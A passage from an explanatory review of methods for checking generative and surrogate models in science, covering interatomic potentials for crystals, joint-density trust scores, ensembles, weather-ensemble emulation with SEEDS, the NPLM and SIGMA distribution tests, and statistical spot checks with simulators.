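The best potentials do very well on standard tests. *Crystoria* (2026) reports that one of them, EquFlashV2, classifies materials as stable or unstable with an accuracy of 97.8% and an F1 score of 0.929. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the test materials were stable. If the mistakes are evenly split between accepting unstable materials and rejecting stable ones, the potential accepts about 1.3% of unstable materials. If only 1% of a generator's crystals were stable, more than half of those the potential accepted would then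 be unstable, even if its error rates were the same on generated crystals as on the test set.

*Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) reports a supplementary test of five generated crystals that had been classified as stable against small vibrations using a potential. DFT calculations gave the same result for all five. This is encouraging, but five crystals are too few to rule out a substantial error rate.

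### When the checker damages a good crystal

A potential can also reject correct structures. To measure this, Šlepavičius, Vaitkus and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Foundational Machine Learning Potentials*, used a potential called M3GNet to relax 317,457 crystals from a public database of experimental structures. They assumed that a correct crystal should barely change. In 99.0% of cases, the relaxation converged without a large change in volume.

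Many of the exceptions were valid crystals. The volume test mostly rejected structures that experimenters had measured at high pressure, because the relaxation assumed zero pressure. Passing the test did not guarantee that a structure was valid either. M3GNet consistently distorted metallocenes, compounds in which a metal atom sits between flat rings of carbon. Manual inspection of 327 structures showed that no threshold on energy, force or atomic movement separated valid structures from invalid ones.

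Šlepavičius and colleagues then ran four potentials on 524 structures, chosen mainly because they contained known errors or because M3GNet had handled them poorly. M3GNet and a related model, CHGNet, distorted certain sulfur-containing rings, while two models from another family, PET, preserved them. But the PET models missed a misplaced chlorine atom that M3GNet and CHGNet moved toward its correct position. None of the four reacted clearly when a carbon atom had been recorded in place of nitrogen or boron.

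The distance rules should come first because a learned model can fail when atoms overlap. M3GNet gave one structure with overlapping atoms an energy of −2 billion eV per atom. A program that ranked crystals by energy would have put this impossible structure at the top.

### Scoring the input and the prediction together

A confidence head learns from known errors. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, instead ask whether an input and its prediction belong together. They presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It requires a diffusion model trained on pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as the starting state of a flow, and y is the correct result. A separate surrogate makes the prediction, and the diffusion model calculates the probability density of the pair:

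log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is low when the input is unfamiliar, and the second is low when the prediction is unlikely for that input. Suppose the training data contain only the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). If a surrogate predicts 2 for the input 1, both values are familiar, but the pair (1, 2) never occurs in the data. In principle, the test can therefore detect an ordinary-looking airflow map that belongs to a different inlet speed, which a test of the map alone would miss.

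To calculate the density, a program runs the diffusion model backward from the pair to pure noise, without adding randomness, and adds up how much the path squeezes or spreads neighboring points. The density of the pure noise is known exactly, and combining it with this total gives the density of the pair.

Large errors should be more likely where density is low, because a well-trained surrogate has a small average error, and that limits errors on common cases more tightly than on rare ones. If the average is 1 unit and a kind of case makes up 10% of the data, its average error can't exceed 10 units, or the overall average would be higher. For a kind that makes up 0.1% of the data, the limit is 1,000 units, so rare cases can have large errors, though they don't have to. Raonić and colleagues present a more general form of this argument as a heuristic, not a guarantee.

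They used 32 training examples to set the alarm threshold at 1.5 standard deviations below the median log-density. A prediction counted as bad if its error exceeded the 95th percentile of errors on those examples. The last column of the table shows the share of predictions that were bad and flagged or good and passed.

| Test | AUROC | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.936 | 86% |
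| Navier–Stokes, trained on one type of flow | 0.999 | 99% |
| Navier–Stokes, trained on a mixture | 0.992 | 95% |
| Humidity forecasts from satellite data | 0.992 | 96% |
| Outlining tumors in brain scans | 0.808 | 74% |

For the humidity test, Raonić and colleagues trained the surrogate on data from South America and also applied it to Africa, Asia, and Australia and Oceania. The brain test included a type of MRI scan and a viewing direction that were not in the training data. Much of the high AUROC may therefore come from recognizing data from a different source, which is easier than finding the few bad predictions among familiar cases.

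In the mixed Navier–Stokes test, checking the input alone was not enough, because log p(x) showed no clear relation to the prediction error. One family of flows had the most probable starting states but also large errors.

The joint test handles gaps in the training data better than a confidence head might, because a pair unlike anything in the data should get a low density even if no one has seen the surrogate fail there. But like the internal signals of a diffusion model, it misses errors that are also in the training data, and it may flag a correct prediction for a new kind of flow.

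### Comparison with ensembles

The usual alternative is an ensemble. Engineers train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Each model starts from different random weights, and sometimes the models also differ in design or training data. Like trajectory variance, this method misses any error that all the models share.

The crystal study shows how much the choice of models matters. The initial forces on atoms predicted by the two related potentials M3GNet and CHGNet agreed closely (R² = 0.94), as did those predicted by the two PET models (0.96). Agreement between the families was weaker. An ensemble of M3GNet and CHGNet would have missed the problem with the sulfur rings, since both distorted them. Šlepavičius and colleagues recommend combining several potentials, and this should help most when the potentials come from different families. Even then,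 somebody has to decide what to do when the predictions split evenly, as they did for the chlorine atom.

Repeated samples from one model vary even less. The protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both situations, and ten samples of the unbound protein were all closed.

Raonić and colleagues compared the joint test with two methods that imitate an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network. On the wave equation, the joint test was substantially more accurate and much faster. This doesn't show how it would compare with an ensemble of separately trained models, which usually differ more from one another. In the joint test, the same diffusion model worked with four surrogate designs without retraining.

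Using different models also doesn't remove biases in the data they share. Metni, Ruple and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative models for crystalline materials* that certain elements and structure types are heavily overrepresented in crystal databases. Generators and potentials both learn from such databases, so both may perform poorly on the same rare elements and structures.

### What a checker has to be calibrated on

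Engineers have to test a learned checker, like any fast check, on outputs from the generator they use, and they need to know the correct answers for those outputs. Real examples alone are not enough. For example, an interatomic potential can be accurate on known crystals but fail on the strange ones a generator produces.

The joint test needs no correct answers for the new cases, but its threshold is based on training examples whose correct answers came from simulations or observations. The test only sorts predictions into familiar and unfamiliar, so to estimate the error from the density, Raonić and colleagues fitted a curve to about 64 new cases with known answers. For the flow problems, each of those answers required a simulation.

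Calibration should also include rejected outputs. In the magnet search, running DFT on a random sample of the discarded crystals would have shown how many good ones the predictors had rejected. For disordered proteins, the reference annotations come from laboratory methods such as nuclear magnetic resonance rather than from simulation. These methods are slow and still leave many regions unstudied.

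A new generator may also need a new calibration. AlphaFold 3 often gives the same region a higher confidence score (pLDDT) than AlphaFold 2 does, so a threshold chosen for AlphaFold 2 may accept more invented structure from AlphaFold 3.

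## What can be verified by testing many outputs together?

The checks described so far score one output at a time. This may not work for a chaotic system, even with unlimited computing time, because a correct generated flow and a correct simulation usually differ in detail. Researchers can still test whether a large set of outputs has the right statistics.

### Why two correct simulations disagree

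In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a difference of one millionth grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, it becomes as large as the flow itself after about 14 units. *Turbulence generation and data assimilation in wall-bounded flows* (2026) notes that two turbulence simulations with nearly identical starting states diverge in this way, yet can produce statistically indistinguishable turbulence. The eddies appear in different places, but with the same range of sizes and strengths.

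Comparing such flows point by point favors blurred outputs. Suppose the velocity at a point varies around its mean with variance σ². If two correct simulations have diverged until their details are unrelated, one has an expected squared error of 2σ² when measured against the other. A map that shows only the mean has an expected squared error of σ², although it contains no eddies. Point-by-point comparison still makes sense when the inputs nearly determine the answer, as when a model fills a small gap in a measured flow.

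Squared error is also insensitive to fine detail, so Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, argue that tests should cover how energy passes between scales, how often extreme values occur and whether the flow obeys conservation laws.

A set of outputs can look right and pass several such tests without having the right distribution. Roy and Driscoll (2026), in *Amortized Generative Modeling of Invariant Measures across A Family of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDEs*, studied a one-dimensional equation used to model unstable flame fronts. They trained a diffusion model on 160 versions of the equation, from steady to strongly chaotic. For each of 160 other versions, they compared 10,000 generated states with 10,000 simulated ones. The generated and simulated states looked the same in the chaotic examples they plotted. But for the strongly chaotic versions, a classifier trained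 to tell them apart had a median accuracy of about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the diffusion model only on strongly chaotic versions, the classifier's median accuracy fell to 61%.

One of their tests can't be run on a single output. The equation feeds energy into broad waves and removes it from fine ones. A single state can be gaining or losing energy, but over a long run the gains and losses must cancel. The generated samples matched the simulated ones on this balance to within a median of 0.2%. The classifier could still tell them apart because it also uses how the waves vary together, but its accuracy doesn't show what is wrong with the generated samples. Biferale and Buzzicotti warn that success on simple chaotic equations like this one is weak evidence about three-dimensional turbulence.

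### Hundreds of forecasts from two

Weather is chaotic, so forecasters run their simulation many times with slightly different starting states. Each run is a member of the ensemble, and the share of members with rain gives a first estimate of the chance of rain. Every member is a full simulation, so limited computing power keeps weather centers to 10 to 50 members, too few to estimate the probability of rare events well. An event with a probability of 1% has a 73% chance of not appearing in any of 31 members, and estimating its probability to within about 10% of its value takes 10,000 members.

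*Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models* (Li, Carver and colleagues, 2024) describes SEEDS, a system built to supply the missing members. It takes two forecasts, the seeds, from the 31-member US ensemble. A diffusion model trained on 20 years of past forecasts then generates 512 more in under three minutes. Each new forecast is a global map of eight quantities, including temperature, pressure and wind, for a single future date.

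Across 2022, the generated ensemble was far more accurate than the two seeds and only slightly less accurate than the full US ensemble. A second version, trained partly on reconstructions of past weather to correct the US system's biases, predicted surface temperature better than the full ensemble and roughly matched it on pressure and wind.

In a section titled "Hallucination or in-filling?", Li and colleagues ask whether the extra ensemble members contain real information. They measured how widely the members differed at each place and compared this spread with that of the full ensemble. For forecasts between four and ten days ahead, the generated ensemble's spread matched the full ensemble's better than either the spread of the two seeds or the usual spread for the time of year did. They suggest the model fills in possibilities that the seeds leave out, but concede that their tests can't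 rule out hallucinations in individual members.

The spread test in particular can't show whether individual maps are realistic. For comparison, Li and colleagues drew maps from a simple statistical model that had the full ensemble's mean and variance at every location but treated each location separately. That model has the right spread by construction, yet its maps don't look like weather. SEEDS did much better, producing realistic pressure patterns and a realistic amount of detail at each scale.

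Rathkopf, who uses SEEDS as a case study, explains what a hallucination would be here. A member doesn't claim that the weather will turn out a certain way, only that it could. It misrepresents the weather if its values can't occur together. His example is hydrostatic balance, the near-equality between gravity and the upward push of air pressure. It links the thickness of a layer of air to its average temperature T:

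thickness = (R × T / g) × ln(p₁/p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the bottom and top, g is gravitational acceleration and R is the gas constant for air. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, air at 0 °C forms a layer about 5,540 meters thick, and air at −10 °C forms one about 200 meters thinner. A map that shows a 5,540-meter layer at −10 °C is therefore physically impossible, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

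Rathkopf argues that there are too many such relations to write a test for each. Even this one would be hard to test on SEEDS, because its maps give the temperature only near the ground and about 1.5 kilometers up, which leaves most of the layer with no temperature to put into the formula.

### How much harm can a few bad members do?

Rathkopf answers that one bad member in an ensemble of 512 hardly matters. The ensemble remains a useful guide as long as hallucinations are neither too common nor too correlated.

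This is right for common events. Suppose a share ε of the members is bad, the event has a true probability p, and it appears in a share q of the bad members. If the good members are accurate, a large ensemble will be off by

ε × (q − p)

which is never more than ε. The table shows the possible estimates when 1% of the members are bad.

| True probability | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
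| 30% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 1.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.099% | 1.099% |

The error in the first row is too small to matter, but the estimate in the last row could be 11 times too high. Generating more members doesn't help, because it reduces only the random error.

The problem is worse for someone who picks out the extreme members to study, as Li and colleagues recommend. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and 1% of members are bad. If a tenth of the bad members show the event, about half of all the members that show it are bad.

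Rathkopf's condition about correlation is also hard to meet. All the members come from one network, so a flaw in the network can bias many of them in the same direction. If the network produces heat waves too often, generating 10,000 members will make the estimate of their frequency more precise but won't correct the error.

Li and colleagues highlight the heat in Lisbon on 14 July 2022. A week earlier, none of the 31 members of the conventional ensemble forecast predicted near-surface temperatures as high as those that occurred, while the generated ensembles covered the observed temperatures much better. One success is weak evidence, since an ensemble that was too wide would also have covered them.

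Their results for all of 2022 are more convincing. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), which penalizes both exaggerated and missed risks. For values at least three standard deviations from normal, which would occur about once in 740 cases on each side of a bell curve, SEEDS scored slightly better than the full ensemble. Bad members were therefore not common enough to spoil these forecasts. But the test covered only one quantity in one place at a time, so it provides little evidence about combinations such as heat with strong wind.

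Evidence from other models is mixed. According to *Understanding machine learning weather prediction by designing a cost-efficient model*, DeepMind's later diffusion model GenCast beat the 50-member European ensemble on more than 96% of targets and also predicted extremes such as tropical cyclones better. Biferale and Buzzicotti, however, consider data-driven forecasts in general less robust for extremes and rare local events.

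Rathkopf adds that the share of ensemble members showing rain is not automatically the probability of rain. Forecasters have to check that it rains on about 30% of the days when 30% of the members predict it. They have an advantage over most engineers because they can observe the true weather every day instead of having to simulate it.

### Testing a whole distribution

Particle physicists also use generated outputs in bulk. They compare the number of collisions of each kind in a detector with the number their theory predicts, so a wrong proportion in the generated outputs can look like evidence of a new particle. Diefenbacher and colleagues write that for fast simulation, an uncertainty for each sample is "largely meaningless".

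The simplest test compares histograms of one quantity at a time, but it misses errors in how quantities are related. Suppose two quantities are each +1 or −1 equally often. If they always agree in the real data and always disagree in the generated data, both histograms match even though every generated item is wrong.

The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), originally a tool for finding unknown particles in collider data, tests all the quantities together. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, apply it to generators in five steps:

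1. Collect a large reference sample R from the trusted simulator and a smaller sample D from the generator.
2. Train a classifier to tell them apart. It learns a function f(x), a sum of many smooth bumps, that approximates the logarithm of the generated density divided by the reference density. Where the two agree, f is zero.
3. Combine the values of f into one number, t = 2 × [Σ f(x) over D − (N_D/N_R) × Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over R], where N_D and N_R are the sample sizes.
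4. Repeat the test with fresh reference data in place of D. The classifier always finds some chance differences, and these runs show how large t gets when nothing is wrong.
5. Work out how often chance alone would give a t as large as the observed one, and express this as a Z-score. A Z of 3 corresponds to about 1 in 740, and a Z of 5 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

Suppose a certain type of jet (a spray of particles) makes up 10% of the reference sample and 12% of the generated one. Then f is ln 1.2 = 0.18 for that type and ln(0.88/0.90) = −0.022 for the rest. With 1,000 generated jets, the sum over R is zero and t is about 4.2. With 10,000 jets, t is about 42. The generator is equally wrong in both cases, but the larger sample gives ten times as much evidence.

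Cappelli and colleagues found this pattern in FlowSim, a fast generator that describes each jet by 16 quantities.

| Generated jets tested | Median Z-score |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 11.8 |

FlowSim passes easily with 5,000 jets and fails badly with 200,000. Cappelli and colleagues therefore use the test to limit how many jets to generate. The Z-score stays below 3 up to about 40,000 jets. This limit is useful only if the analysis that will use the jets is no more sensitive than NPLM. An analysis that concentrates on one rare kind of jet might reveal a flaw with fewer jets.

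The test also needs a lot of trusted data. Each reference sample contained a million jets, drawn from about 15 million that the conventional simulator had produced. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that producing a very large validation set defeats the purpose of a fast simulator.

### Allowing for the model's own uncertainty

A strong enough test will reject every generator, even one of exactly the right form. Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is a bell curve fitted to 10,000 points. Its mean will typically be off by about 0.01. A million test points determine the true mean to within about 0.001, a tenth of that error, so the test rejects the model. The result depends more on the sizes of the two samples than on the quality of the model.

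Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues published a remedy in October 2026, in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*. Their method, SIGMA, models the data as a sum of bell curves and calculates how uncertain each parameter is. The test then compares two fits to the test data. In the first, the parameters can shift, with a penalty that grows as they move beyond their uncertainty. The second also allows local bumps like those in NPLM. The test treats only the improvement from the bumps as evidence against the model. In the example, shifting the mean by 0.01 incurs almost no penalty and removes the discrepancy, so the model passes.

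To find out how large an improvement to expect by chance, Badaracco and colleagues draw new training sets from the fitted model and refit it to each one. They tried the new test on two problems, each with 100,000 training points. On an artificial problem, the ordinary test was reliable only below 10,000 test points and almost always rejected the model at 100,000, while the new test remained reliable up to 200,000. On simulated jets described by four numbers, the ordinary test began to fail before 10,000 test points, and the new one worked up to 20,000.

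The method suits data with only a few quantities, because the number of parameters grows quickly as quantities are added. It also doesn't make up for a model that is too simple to fit the data. An earlier version, described in *An end-to-end pipeline for uncertainty-aware validation of generative AI*, used groups of neural networks instead of bell curves, but Badaracco and colleagues now find that such groups capture only part of the uncertainty. A model with large uncertainties passes more easily, so anyone who uses its samples has to include those uncertainties in the final result.

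Badaracco and colleagues write that generated samples can't add information to the training data. Diefenbacher and colleagues report that a large generated sample can nevertheless be closer to the truth than the training set, and call this amplification. The bell curve shows how both can be true. A smooth curve fitted to 100 points usually describes the population better than a histogram of the same points, because it adds the assumption that the true distribution is smooth. The gain isn't real where that assumption is false, for instance at a sharp edge.

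### Spot checks with the simulator

When each output clearly passes or fails, as a bracket does under a given load, an engineer can test a generator more simply by simulating n randomly chosen outputs and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in n runs, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

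Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 runs without a failure. At five minutes per run, that is 25 hours of computing for the metamaterial shells. For the gas turbine combustor, at 96 core hours per run, it is 28,800 core hours. A bound of 0.1% takes ten times as many runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The number of simulation runs needed doesn't depend on how many outputs the engineer later uses. For the 250,000 generated combustor designs, these runs take about 0.1% of the computing time needed to simulate them all. A user who can accept a small share of failures therefore avoids most of the computing needed to check every output, but someone who needs only a few designs saves no computing time.

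The bound holds only for the conditions sampled, so if the 300 runs covered inlet speeds from 0.1 to 0.3 meters per second, it doesn't apply at 0.5. The generator can also fail every time on some group of cases even when the average is within the bound. If that group makes up 0.5% of the outputs, there is a 22% chance that the 300 runs include none of it. The sample must also come from the outputs that people will actually use. A check on random designs doesn't cover those that an optimizer picks by exploiting the model's mistakes.

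In a chaotic flow, a correct output can differ from any one simulation, so the engineer has to check a property that all correct outputs share, such as conservation of mass or an average drag that hardly varies between runs.

### Which output is false?

These methods can show that a generator is good enough for a particular use, but not which of its outputs are false. NPLM comes closest, because its classifier also gives every item a score. Cappelli and colleagues used the highest-scoring 1% to show that a poorly trained generator made errors mainly in the tails of the distribution, which helps a developer improve the model. But a high score means only that the generator produces too many items of that kind. In the example with 12% instead of 10%, two of every twelve such jets are surplus, but there is no way to tell which two.

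This matters when somebody relies on a single output. *Kilometer-scale convection-allowing model emulation using generative diffusion modeling* explains that meteorologists tend to judge tornado risk from the predicted structure of storms. A predicted storm with an impossible structure could mislead them even if the ensemble has the right statistics. An engineer who wants to build one of the combustor designs still has to simulate it, even if the whole set meets the 1% bound.
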